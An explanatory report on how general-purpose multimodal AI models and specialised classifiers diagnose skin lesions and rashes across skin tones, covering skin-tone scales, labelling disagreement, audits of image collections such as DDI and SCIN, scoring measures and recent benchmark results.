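# How general-purpose multimodal AI models perform on skin images across skin tones

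## Skin colour, skin disease and how a model's answer is scored

A general-purpose multimodal model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes in text and images, answers in text, and is not built for a single task. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) report that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness. Some of them attach a photograph of a mole or a rash. Researchers have tested how often the reply is right, and whether it is right less often on dark skin. Their results depend a good deal on who classified the skin colour, who determined the diagnosis, and how the researchers scored the answers.

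### From photograph to diagnosis

The software first cuts the picture into small squares. Claude uses squares 28 pixels wide, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Vision*, and OpenAI describes 32-pixel squares for its recent models, up to GPT-6 Astra. An image encoder turns the squares into lists of numbers, and a projector converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question together and writes a reply. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this three-part design as typical. The design does not restrict the reply to a list of skin diseases. The model generates a diagnosis as it would any other text, so the wording of the question can change it.

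The software shrinks large pictures, which can remove detail. A photograph 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 2,576 pixels on Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1,456 on earlier ones. A mole that was 150 pixels across is then about 100 pixels across on the newer models and 57 on the older ones, or roughly two squares. This is a problem for photographs of large areas, such as a whole back, but not for close-ups. Anthropic warns users not to treat Claude's output as a substitute for professional diagnosis, and OpenAI advises against using its models for medical advice at all.

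A specialised classifier is a narrower model, trained on labelled skin images to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one open-source example on harmless lesions in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*. It takes a dermoscopic image (a picture through a lighted magnifying lens held to the skin) and returns an estimated risk of melanoma from 0 to 100%. It cannot name other conditions, such as eczema, and it takes no question whose wording could affect the result. That makes it easy to score. A general-purpose model produces free text that somebody has to read and mark, and it may reply differently if shown the same photograph again.

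### The same disease on different skin

Inflamed skin carries extra blood, which looks red on light skin but is much harder to see through the pigment of dark skin. Alia Galadari, a dermatologist who trained in France on mostly light-skinned patients and now works in the United Arab Emirates, describes the effects in HCPLive's *Skin of Color Savvy* (2026). Eczema, which most textbooks show as red patches, may appear on dark skin as small bumps around the hair follicles with thickened skin between them. Psoriasis forms thick plaques on dark skin too, but they can be harder to see and tend to be violet or grey. Other lesions look brown. Galadari recalls a patient with severe eczema whose redness barely showed. Doctors' standard severity scores for both diseases count redness, so they may underrate such a patient.

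Melanoma differs across skin tones in location as much as in appearance. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, report that melanomas in people of colour tend to develop on parts of the body that the sun does not reach. Galadari lists acral melanoma, which grows on palms, soles and under nails, among the diagnoses that doctors commonly miss, and she stresses how much harm a delay does. A patient with this cancer might photograph a dark streak in a toenail, which looks very different from the irregular mole on a pale back that most people picture. Galadari also lists mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin whose only visible sign in children can be patches of altered pigment.

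Galadari advises doctors to move the light, change the angle, use a dermoscope and give more weight to texture when colour is muted. Someone who sends a chatbot one phone picture can do little of this, and thickened skin is hard to see in a flat image. A model is at a further disadvantage if its training pictures are mostly of light skin. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which specialised classifiers did better on skin colours similar to those in their training set.

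### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

To test whether a model does worse on darker skin, researchers have to sort people by skin colour. Dermatologists mostly do this with the Fitzpatrick scale, which measures how readily skin burns and tans rather than its colour. Thomas Fitzpatrick of Harvard devised it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet A light for psoriasis patients with white skin. According to Goon and colleagues, he first used eye and skin colour, found them misleading, and switched to how readily a person tans. Type I always burns and never tans. Type II usually burns, type III occasionally, type IV rarely and type V very rarely, while type VI supposedly never burns. According to *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, the scale began with four types for fairer skin, and the two darker types came later.

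Goon and colleagues object that the Fitzpatrick description "never burns" is false and gives patients and doctors a false sense of security about skin cancer. *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (Garg and McMichael, 2026) adds that types IV to VI each group together very different people. This is a problem because most of this research uses "darker skin" to mean types V and VI.

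The main alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale is the Monk scale, ten colour swatches that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google. Weir and colleagues compared both scales with readings from a colorimeter, a device that measures colour at the skin's surface, in 47 patients at a cancer centre. On an index of how cleanly each scale's categories separate in measured colour, where lower is better, Monk scored 2.70 and Fitzpatrick 10.59. On a second index both scores were close to zero, so even the Monk categories overlap heavily. The study determined Fitzpatrick types with a questionnaire about burning and tanning, the scale's intended method, so its results don't cover types guessed from a photograph.

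The choice of scale can also change the result of a fairness test. When Weir and colleagues ran the melanoma classifier on harmless lesions, its risk scores differed more between Monk shades than between Fitzpatrick types, and lesions on shades 8 and 9 got higher scores on average. Sorting the same pictures by Fitzpatrick type could understate a real gap.

Measuring colour directly sounds like the way out. The usual quantity is the individual typology angle, which combines a reading of lightness, L\*, with one of yellowness, b\*:

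ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

At a yellowness (b\*) of 15, skin with a lightness (L\*) of 65 has an individual typology angle of 45°, which is light, and skin with a lightness of 35 has an angle of −45°, which is dark. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device's repeat readings nearly matched, but one device read about 36° darker than the other on average. In the worst case, the device that read darker placed a person who reported type I skin in the range for type VI.

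### Who assigns the label

A skin tone label may come from the patient, a doctor who sees the patient in person, or someone looking at a picture. A picture shows one part of the body in one light, and the person labelling it cannot ask the patient about sunburn. Groh and colleagues gave 320 textbook photographs to three dermatologists, two companies that pool the judgements of many crowd workers, and an algorithm that converts the typology angle into a Fitzpatrick type. Weir and colleagues compared crowd workers' labels for dermoscopic images with the types that dermatologists had assigned in person. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports figures for two annotators using the Monk scale, and *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* compares an AI labeller with a dermatologist.

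| Comparison | Scale | Same label | Within one step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist and dermatologist | Fitzpatrick | 50–55% | 92–94% | Groh and colleagues |
| Crowd and dermatologist | Fitzpatrick | 38–58% | 79–94% | Groh and colleagues |
| Colour algorithm and dermatologist | Fitzpatrick | 27–40% | 69–76% | Groh and colleagues |
| Crowd and in-person type | Fitzpatrick | 55.8% | not given | Weir and colleagues |
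| AI labeller and dermatologist | Fitzpatrick | 45.7% | 90.7% | *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* |
| Annotator and annotator | Monk | 38.8% | 88% | *Skin Tone in the Wild* |

Researchers tend to accept one-step errors in skin tone labels. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) counts photographers' and crowd workers' labels as aligned with Monk's own if they are within one step. But one step matters when it moves a photograph into a different group. In the data from Groh and colleagues, one dermatologist put 78 photographs in types V and VI, and another put 23 of them in type III or IV. If nearly a third of the "darker skin" group can change groups depending on who labels them, a true difference between groups will tend to look smaller than it is.

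Patients and doctors also disagree about skin type. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected photographs from internet users in the United States. Among contributors who reported their own Fitzpatrick type, 16.4% chose V or VI, while dermatologists working from the photographs assigned only 5.8% to those types. Only half of the contributors reported their type, so the two figures cover different sets of people, but the two labels also differed on many individual images. Ratings also varied with the annotators' country. Annotators in the United States put 3.8% of the images in Monk shades 6 to 10, while annotators in India put 8.0% of the same images in that range.

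Skin type labels can differ even when a doctor sees the patient in person. *A Comparison of Self-reported to Provider Reported Fitzpatrick Skin Type* (Akpunonu, Paulk and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' labels with guardians' for 96 patients at a clinic for burned children. Doctors tended to choose a lighter type, especially for nonwhite children, and disagreement was greatest in the middle of the scale. Agreement was good at type VI, but that result is based on only three children. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between self-reported and observer-reported types. However, they deliberately recruited people with very light and very dark skin, which raises the correlation, and a correlation can stay high even when one group of raters consistently picks a lighter type.

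Evidence from older open models suggests that multimodal models can't be relied on to identify skin colour by themselves either. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) asked five of these models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL, to sort images of people in varied lighting into six skin tone categories. They chose the right category 40 to 49% of the time. About three quarters of the images came from an image generator, so these figures may not carry over exactly to real photographs.

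### Biopsy or opinion

Scoring a model also requires a correct answer to compare with its own. For a biopsy-confirmed lesion, that answer comes from examining tissue under a microscope, the accepted standard for skin cancer. Most rashes are not biopsied, so the answer is a dermatologist's opinion, sometimes based on a photograph alone. Ward and colleagues argue that many common conditions suit this kind of labelling, but warn that their labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis. The amount of information the dermatologist has makes a large difference. When three dermatologists saw a case along with ten items of information from the patient, they could offer a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain what is there) in 93% of cases. A single dermatologist with only the pictures could do so in 59%.

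Relying on biopsy also skews the sample, because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them. A biopsy-confirmed collection therefore holds many cancers and cancer lookalikes and almost no ordinary rashes. When dermatologists' opinion is the standard, a model is scored on whether it agrees with them, even when they are wrong. Lu cites evidence that doctors diagnose less accurately on darker skin. If so, opinion-based diagnoses are least reliable on darker skin, where accuracy matters most for a comparison across skin tones.

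### Marking the answers

Suppose a model is given 100 photographs of lesions, 20 of them cancers and 80 harmless, and lists three diagnoses for each, most likely first. If the right diagnosis comes first for 45 photographs and second or third for another 25, the model's top-1 accuracy is 45% and its top-3 accuracy is 70%.

Both figures depend on how generous the marker is. Bhagwat and colleagues accept any diagnosis in the same family as the biopsy result, so a reply that names the wrong variety of harmless mole gets full credit. They also work out, separately, whether the model raised the alarm: a reply counts as flagging cancer if any one of its three diagnoses is an outright cancer. On that rule the invented model might do this:

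| | Cancer | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags cancer | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Model does not flag cancer | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a model checks 100 skin lesions, 20 of them cancers, and flags 50, including 18 of the cancers. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it leaves unflagged, is 60% (48 of 80). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, which is what a worried patient would want to know. Here it is 36% (18 of 50), and it would be lower where cancer is rarer. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged lesions that are harmless, is 96% (48 of 50). Accuracy is a poor guide to these measures. The model classifies 66 of the 100 lesions correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would get 80 right and miss every cancer.

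The measures can also give different results for the same case. If the lesion is a melanoma and the model lists basal cell carcinoma, a wart and a harmless mole, it has flagged cancer but fails on top-3 accuracy. A model that usually lists some cancer third will score very high on sensitivity but raise many false alarms.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the invented model gives 90% confidence for its first answer in 40 of the 100 cases, and 24 of those 40 answers are right. That is only 60%, so the model is overconfident, and a patient can't tell that from the reply.

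Splitting results by skin tone makes each of these figures less precise. The collection that Bhagwat and colleagues used, one of the larger biopsy-confirmed sets with skin-type labels, has 48 cancers in types V and VI. If a model's true sensitivity were 80%, chance could move the figure measured on those 48 by about 11 percentage points either way. The groups may also differ in case mix, meaning which conditions they contain and how hard those are to recognise. Goon and colleagues note that squamous cell carcinoma is the most common skin cancer in people of African descent, followed by basal cell carcinoma. A model that is poor at recognising squamous cell carcinoma could therefore score worse on a darker-skinned group even if skin colour did not affect how well it recognised any one disease.

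## Audits of the image collections: who is pictured and who is missing

Most published tests of general-purpose models on skin images reuse a few public collections, which researchers usually built for specialised classifiers. A collection's contents limit what a test on it can show. For example, a model's score on biopsied moles is a poor predictor of how well it handles rashes.

### Where the pictures come from

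The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs an archive of mostly dermoscopic images. Its best-known part is HAM10000, a set of 10,015 pictures of pigmented lesions, mainly from Austria and Australia. *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* (Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 70 studies of skin AI and found that 28 used ISIC images, more than used any other public source. None of the ISIC sets it describes has Fitzpatrick types. A later release, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 images and adds lesions in awkward places such as nails. According to *DDI-CoCo* (2024), it contains all of HAM10000. Results on "ISIC" and "HAM10000" may therefore come partly from the same pictures, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence.

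Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 photographs from online dermatology atlases, with skin-type labels. Groh (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, sorted them into 114 conditions with between 53 and 653 images each. Almost three quarters of the images show rashes, infections and other conditions that are not growths. According to *SkinCon* (2023), some of the pictures do not show skin, and non-dermatologists assigned the skin types. Carrión and Norouzi (2023), in *FEDD*, put the error rate of the disease labels above 30% and note that no biopsies confirm them. At that error rate, a model that named every disease correctly would score below 70%.

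Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), introduced in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022), is much smaller and much more carefully assembled. The researchers searched Stanford's records for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had had a skin biopsy since 2010. The clinics photograph every lesion before a biopsy, typically with a smartphone held about six inches away. For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the researchers looked for one with the same biopsy result on type I or II skin, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. If they found none, they accepted a lesion from a similar diagnostic category. Patients with type III or IV skin who turned up during the search form an unmatched group.

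Like any biopsy-confirmed collection, DDI contains few of the plainly harmless spots that a worried person might photograph. Its released files also leave out sex, race and the part of the body, as Bhagwat and colleagues note, so a researcher can't use them to check whether a model does worse on palms and soles.

Of these collections, SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, most closely resembles what a chatbot receives. Ward and colleagues placed advertisements next to Google searches such as "rash pictures", and 5,749 people in the United States sent in photographs. After the team removed spam, duplicates and pictures that might show children, 5,033 cases remained. Among contributors who said how long they had had the problem, 54% had noticed it within the past week. The diagnoses are dermatologists' opinions. Three dermatologists reviewed each of the first 750 cases with background information,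 and one reviewed each of the rest. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, found 716 of the triple-reviewed cases in the public release. In only 318 of these (44%) did all three dermatologists think the photographs were good enough to support a diagnosis.

MILK10k pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic image for each of 5,240 biopsied lesions. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) uses it because few biopsy-confirmed collections have skin tone labels. MILK10k's main tone scale runs from 0 for the darkest skin to 5 for the lightest, the reverse of the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, so its labels are easy to misread.

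| Collection | Size and origin | Type of image | Source of diagnosis | Source of skin tone label | Share of darker skin | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (ISIC) | 10,015 images, mainly Austria and Australia | Dermoscopic | Biopsy for cancers, expert consensus for most other lesions | None | Unknown | Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 images, online atlases | Clinical photographs | Atlas labels, no biopsy | Non-dermatologists looking at the picture | 10.2% (V–VI) | Groh; Ward and colleagues |
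| DDI | 656 images, 570 patients, Stanford clinics | Clinical photographs | Biopsy | Clinic notes and photographs, checked by two dermatologists | 31.6% (V–VI) | Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022 |
| SCIN | 5,033 cases, 10,408 images, US internet users | Clinical photographs taken by the public | One to three dermatologists' opinions | Contributors, dermatologists and trained annotators | 5.8% (V–VI) by dermatologists, 16.4% by self-report | Ward and colleagues |
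| MILK10k | 5,240 lesions, two images each | Clinical close-up and dermoscopic | Biopsy | Six-class tone scale | 2.1% (two darkest classes) | Frederickson and colleagues |

The share of dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k is uncertain because published figures differ. Ward and colleagues' breakdown implies about 5.6 images of types I and II for every image of types V and VI, while Carrión and Norouzi give a light-to-dark ratio of 3.6 to 1.

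### What the audits counted

The 2021 review by Daneshjou and colleagues is the best-known audit of the field. It covered 70 studies published between January 2015 and November 2020, which used 1,065,291 images in total. Only 24.2% of those images were open to other researchers. Just 14 studies gave any information on patients' race or ethnicity, and seven on their Fitzpatrick skin type.

Four of those seven had no images of types V or VI. Another grouped types IV to VI together, so the number of its patients with type V or VI skin is unknown. A sixth had one type VI image in its test data. The last tested an existing classifier on a set with 2.0% type V and 0.8% type VI. For comparison, the reviewers cite an estimate that 3.6% of the US population has type V skin and 9% has type VI, and they suspect this estimate is too low.

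The review also found that only 36 of the 56 studies involving skin cancer had a biopsy result for every cancer. The other 20 relied at least partly on people looking at pictures. Dermatologists biopsy about 7.5 lesions for each melanoma they find, so a lesion that a panel labels melanoma from a picture may often be a harmless mole.

When Ward and colleagues released SCIN, they compared it with older collections. PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone pictures from Brazil, has 0.7% of its images in types V and VI, and two smaller collections, PH2 and SKINL2, have none. The diseases differ as much as the skin tones do:

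| Collection | Rashes and infections | Harmless growths | Cancers and precancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIN | 89% | 4% | 1% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 64% | 13% | 14% |
| DDI | 4% | 66% | 27% |
| HAM10000 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 0% | 21% | 79% |

A model could therefore do well on HAM10000 and badly on SCIN, or the reverse, and both results could be correct. If a model's cancer warnings were right a quarter of the time on DDI, they would be right far less often among the people who sent pictures to SCIN, because a smaller proportion of those pictures show cancer.

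Percentages don't show how few pictures of the darkest skin there are. MILK10k has only six lesions in its darkest skin-tone class. If a model got all six right, its true accuracy could still be as low as about 54%. Frederickson and colleagues merged those six with the second-darkest class to get 111 lesions, then dropped the ones that pathologists could not call benign or malignant, which left 92. They cut every other class to 92 to balance the comparison, but their "darkest" group still consists almost entirely of lesions from the second-darkest class.

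SCIN also has too few cancers to compare across skin tones, though it can support such a comparison for rashes. Dermatologists could assign 2,835 of its cases to a category in the condition list, and 0.85% of those, about 24 cases, were malignant. If the malignant share is the same for every skin type, one or two of those 24 cases are on type V or VI skin.

Groups shrink further when researchers compare the same diseases across skin tones. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) narrowed Fitzpatrick17k to moles and two common cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, which left 1,037 images of types I and II and 135 of types V and VI. DDI starts with nearly equal groups, 208 images of types I and II and 207 of types V and VI, but a similar filter kept 136 of the first group and only 81 of the second.

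The collections also have gaps in age, race and ethnicity. Only 3% of the SCIN contributors who gave their age were 70 or older, compared with 11% of the US population, and Black, Hispanic and Asian people were under-represented. According to Stanford University, DDI had no photographs of Asian patients. The university has since released DDI-2, which has 665 photographs of biopsied conditions from 550 Asian patients in the United States. About three quarters of the photographs show lesions, and most of the rest show rashes.

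None of the collections in the table was gathered in Africa. PASSION, which is not in the table, comes from sub-Saharan countries, but it covers common childhood conditions such as eczema, scabies and impetigo, so it can't be used to test whether a model recognises skin cancer. The Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSKCC) in New York has released 4,879 dermoscopic images with detailed skin tone measurements. All the lesions are assumed to be benign, so the set can be used to count false alarms but not missed cancers.

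### DDI's results in 2022

DDI was first used to test three specialised classifiers. The researchers collected outputs from ModelDerm, which was available online, in December 2020. They trained the other two themselves, DeepDerm on a mixture of clinical and dermoscopic images and the third model on HAM10000 alone.

Daneshjou and colleagues scored the three classifiers mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data. On DDI, ModelDerm scored 0.65, DeepDerm 0.56 and the HAM10000 model 0.67.

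Three dermatologists who had not seen the images before also judged each one benign or malignant, and the researchers took the majority vote. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for types I and II first, then for types V and VI.

| | AUROC, all diseases | AUROC, common diseases | Sensitivity, all cancers | Sensitivity, common cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 41% / 12% | 45% / 25% |
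| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 69% / 23% | 71% / 31% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 2% / 6% | 2% / 6% |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 84% / 40% | 93% / 62% |

All three classifiers ranked lesions less well on dark skin, and so did the dermatologists. The HAM10000 model's cut-off suited its own training pictures, but with it the model classified almost every DDI lesion as benign, so its sensitivity was close to zero in both groups. The dermatologists' sensitivity on light and dark skin is 72% and 59% in the paper's text, but 84% and 40% in its table. The table is probably right, because the p-value printed beside the first pair, 0.0000088, is far too small for a gap of that size in groups of about 50 but fits the second pair well.

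Picture quality does not seem to explain the gap. The dermatologists' quality ratings did not differ significantly between the light and dark skin groups. DeepDerm did worse on photographs with rulers or pen marks, but these were rarer in the photographs of dark skin.

Disease is a more serious rival explanation. The researchers called a disease uncommon if fewer than 1 person in 10,000 gets it, or if dermatologists judged it so where the literature had no figure. On that definition the cancers divide very unevenly:

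| Cancers in DDI | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, melanoma | 42 | 65 | 16 |
| Uncommon: mycosis fungoides and another T-cell lymphoma, Kaposi sarcoma, leukaemia in the skin, cancers spread from elsewhere, sebaceous carcinoma and two others | 7 | 9 | 32 |
| Total | 49 | 74 | 48 |

Two thirds of the cancers on dark skin are uncommon types, compared with one in seven on light skin. This was possible because the matching rule let the researchers substitute a similar cancer when they could not find the same one. At least 25 of the 32 uncommon cancers on dark skin have no match with the same diagnosis on light skin. The harmless lesions are much better matched, with common diagnoses making up 148 of 159 on light skin and 140 of 159 on dark skin.

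The paper does not count each cancer by skin type. Those counts would be useful, since the patches of mycosis fungoides look nothing like a melanoma. Anyone with access to the released data could produce them, because every image has a diagnosis. Bhagwat and colleagues, who ran two general-purpose models on the whole collection in 2026, ask future researchers to work out which diagnoses drive the differences.

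The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the case mix matters. They imply that the dermatologists caught about 39 of the 42 common cancers on light skin and 10 of the 16 on dark skin. For uncommon cancers, they caught about 2 of 7 (29%) on light skin and 9 of 32 (28%) on dark skin. With the light-skin group's mix of common and uncommon cancers, they would have caught about 58% of the cancers on dark skin instead of 40%. With the dark-skin group's mix, they would have caught about 50% of the cancers on light skin instead of 84%. Case mix therefore explains between two fifths and three quarters of the 44-point gap, depending on which group's mix is used for both. The rest could be due to skin colour, differences among the common cancers, or chance, since only 16 of the common cancers were on dark skin.

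On common diseases, the dermatologists' AUROC was practically the same for light and dark skin, meaning they could tell cancers from harmless lesions about equally well in both groups. But they were more reluctant to call a lesion malignant on dark skin, so they missed more cancers there (sensitivity was 31 percentage points lower) and raised fewer false alarms (specificity was 79%, against 61% on light skin). ModelDerm shows the same pattern. DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model still had a lower AUROC on dark skin for common diseases, although the confidence intervals overlap.

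Daneshjou and colleagues concede that their matching did not cover every confounder. They emphasize that further training on DDI closed the gap for the two models they could retrain. This shows the gap was not inevitable, but the retraining also added examples of the uncommon cancers, so the result doesn't separate the effect of skin colour from that of disease.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a later systematic review and meta-analysis of classifiers, also reports worse performance on darker skin. Its pooled AUROC is 0.07 lower on darker skin, a smaller gap than the 0.09 to 0.15 for the three classifiers on DDI. It attributes the gap to unbalanced training data. That is plausible, but any mismatch in diseases in the underlying studies also affects the pooled figure.

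### What general-purpose models learned from

Researchers could examine the pictures used to train the specialised classifiers. ModelDerm was trained on pictures of white and Asian patients, and the other two on pictures of mostly white patients. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can make the same check for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Dolphin and Knowles tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and describe all three as having no disclosed medical fine-tuning. That description covers only what the companies have announced about extra medical training, not how many skin photographs were in the general training data, which diseases they showed or on what skin tones. An indirect clue comes from Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*, which reports that dark skin appeared in 10.2% of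 4,000 pictures of skin conditions made by four image generators in mid-2024, and in 6.0% of those made by ChatGPT-4o.

Secrecy about the training data also makes test scores hard to trust. If a test photograph and its diagnosis were in that data, a model may reproduce the memorized diagnosis instead of inferring it from the picture. It can't do this with a patient's new photograph, so the score would overstate its accuracy for new patients. The effect on a comparison between skin tones is harder to predict because it depends on which pictures were in the training data.

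The risk that a model was trained on the images is probably highest for Fitzpatrick17k, because its photographs were already on public websites that show what named diseases look like. HAM10000 has been freely available since 2018. Ward and colleagues ran SCIN's photographs through a reverse image search and removed any with near-identical copies online, so the pictures should have been new to any model trained before the release in 2024. They have been open to download since then and may well be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

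DDI has the strictest terms of use among the collections commonly used to test models. Stanford University requires users to register, forbids them to share the images and bars commercial use, which on a plain reading includes training a commercial chatbot. These terms make it less likely that models were trained on the images, but a company that followed them could still have picked up copies that someone else had posted against the rules.

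## Benchmark tests of overall accuracy on public images

How much an accuracy gap between skin tones matters depends partly on how accurate the models are overall. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a skin-image test of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest test used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on images of biopsied lesions. For rashes, the most careful recent comparison with dermatologists used cheaper models.

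### Two hundred biopsied lesions

*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on a random sample of 200 lesions from MILK10k, a dataset with a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image of each lesion. Half of the lesions needed attention: 30 melanomas, 25 basal cell carcinomas, 25 squamous cell carcinomas and 20 actinic keratoses, which are rough, sun-damaged patches that can turn into cancer. The other half were 50 moles and 50 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths). Even these had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy, so they are harder to diagnose than the average mole.

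Lynch, a dermatologist, gave the models both images and no information about the patient. Each model had to pick one of the six diagnoses or answer "unsure", rate its confidence, give a runner-up, and assess whether the patient could safely go home without treatment, a biopsy or a further visit. For comparison, Lynch used a specialised classifier, Inception v3, which is a convolutional neural network (an older type of image model) that Google published in 2015. Lynch trained it further on skin images for about twenty minutes.

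| Biopsy result | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All correct first answers | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

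Answering "mole" every time would have scored 25%, so the general-purpose models had some ability to tell lesions apart. But the classifier beat both by about 20 percentage points, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 200 lesions. The figures for single diseases are much less certain, because models of equal skill could easily identify 8, 11 and 13 of 30 melanomas.

Most of the gap between the two general-purpose models and the classifier comes from the harmless lesions. GPT-6 Astra got 29 of those 100 right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 39 and the classifier got 63. Scores were closer on the 100 lesions that needed attention, where GPT-6 Astra got 55 right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 46 and the classifier got 62. When second choices also counted, GPT-6 Astra got 134 of all 200 lesions right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 138 and the classifier got 173.

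Each general-purpose model also overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra labelled 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, which makes its perfect score on that cancer much less impressive. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled 53 lesions as actinic keratosis, of which 12 were. *Classifying Skin Disease With GPT-4o* (2026) found that this older OpenAI model recognised 83% of the melanomas in HAM10000 when the prompt included the patient's details and the lesion's location, but only 37% of the basal cell carcinomas, and that its answers favoured both cancers. A model that often answers "melanoma" will catch most melanomas whatever its skill, so the gap between this 83% and GPT-6 Astra's 8 out of 30 doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse at recognising melanoma.

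Whether a lesion needs a doctor matters more to a patient than its exact name, and by that standard the classifier no longer leads GPT-6 Astra on melanoma. The classifier labelled 14 of the 30 melanomas as harmless, 8 of them as moles and 6 as seborrhoeic keratoses. GPT-6 Astra identified 8 melanomas correctly and labelled 14 as basal cell carcinoma, which is also a cancer, so it labelled at most 8 as harmless. However, Lynch also set a cut-off on the classifier's scores, so a harmless label did not necessarily mean sending the patient home.

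Some of the answers about discharge were dangerous. Both general-purpose models mistook a thin invasive melanoma on an ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised discharge, while the classifier identified it correctly. GPT-6 Astra labelled another melanoma, which had very little pigment, as basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence. Both models also made an overcautious error, mistaking a seborrhoeic keratosis on a leg for an actinic keratosis and advising against discharge. Lynch picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

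### The classifier's home advantage

The classifier learned from 68,011 images in the ISIC archive, which also hosts MILK10k, while the general-purpose models got no examples. Lynch removed the 200 test lesions from the training data, along with every other photograph of the same lesions or patients, so the classifier can't have memorised their diagnoses. But the remaining images may well have included other MILK10k lesions, photographed in the same clinics with the same equipment. A classifier trained on such images can learn patterns specific to the collection as well as what the diseases look like, including roughly how often a suspicious brown spot turns out to be a mole.

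This kind of familiarity can greatly improve a model's performance. The three older classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues tested did far worse on DDI than on their original test data. If Inception v3's performance dropped as much on images from an unfamiliar clinic, its lead over the general-purpose models could disappear. Testing all three models on lesions from a hospital that contributed no images to the archive would show whether it does.

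The general-purpose models may also have seen MILK10k in training, since it has been public since 2025, but they scored 42%, so it can't have helped them much. The classifier also relied mostly on the dermoscopic image, which a patient at home with a phone doesn't have. Lynch's test is therefore closer to a clinician asking for a second opinion than to a patient asking a chatbot.

A small classifier that beats GPT-6 Astra may still be less accurate than a dermatologist. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a *JAMA Dermatology* study that compared specialised models with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, including deliberately difficult ones. Choosing among nine diagnostic categories, the physicians were right 65.9% of the time and an early convolutional network was right 56.7% of the time. PanDerm, a newer and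 broader dermatology model, reached 72.2%, while physicians with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy reached 74.2%. A second version of PanDerm, which also used clinical photographs and patient details, reached only 66.3%.

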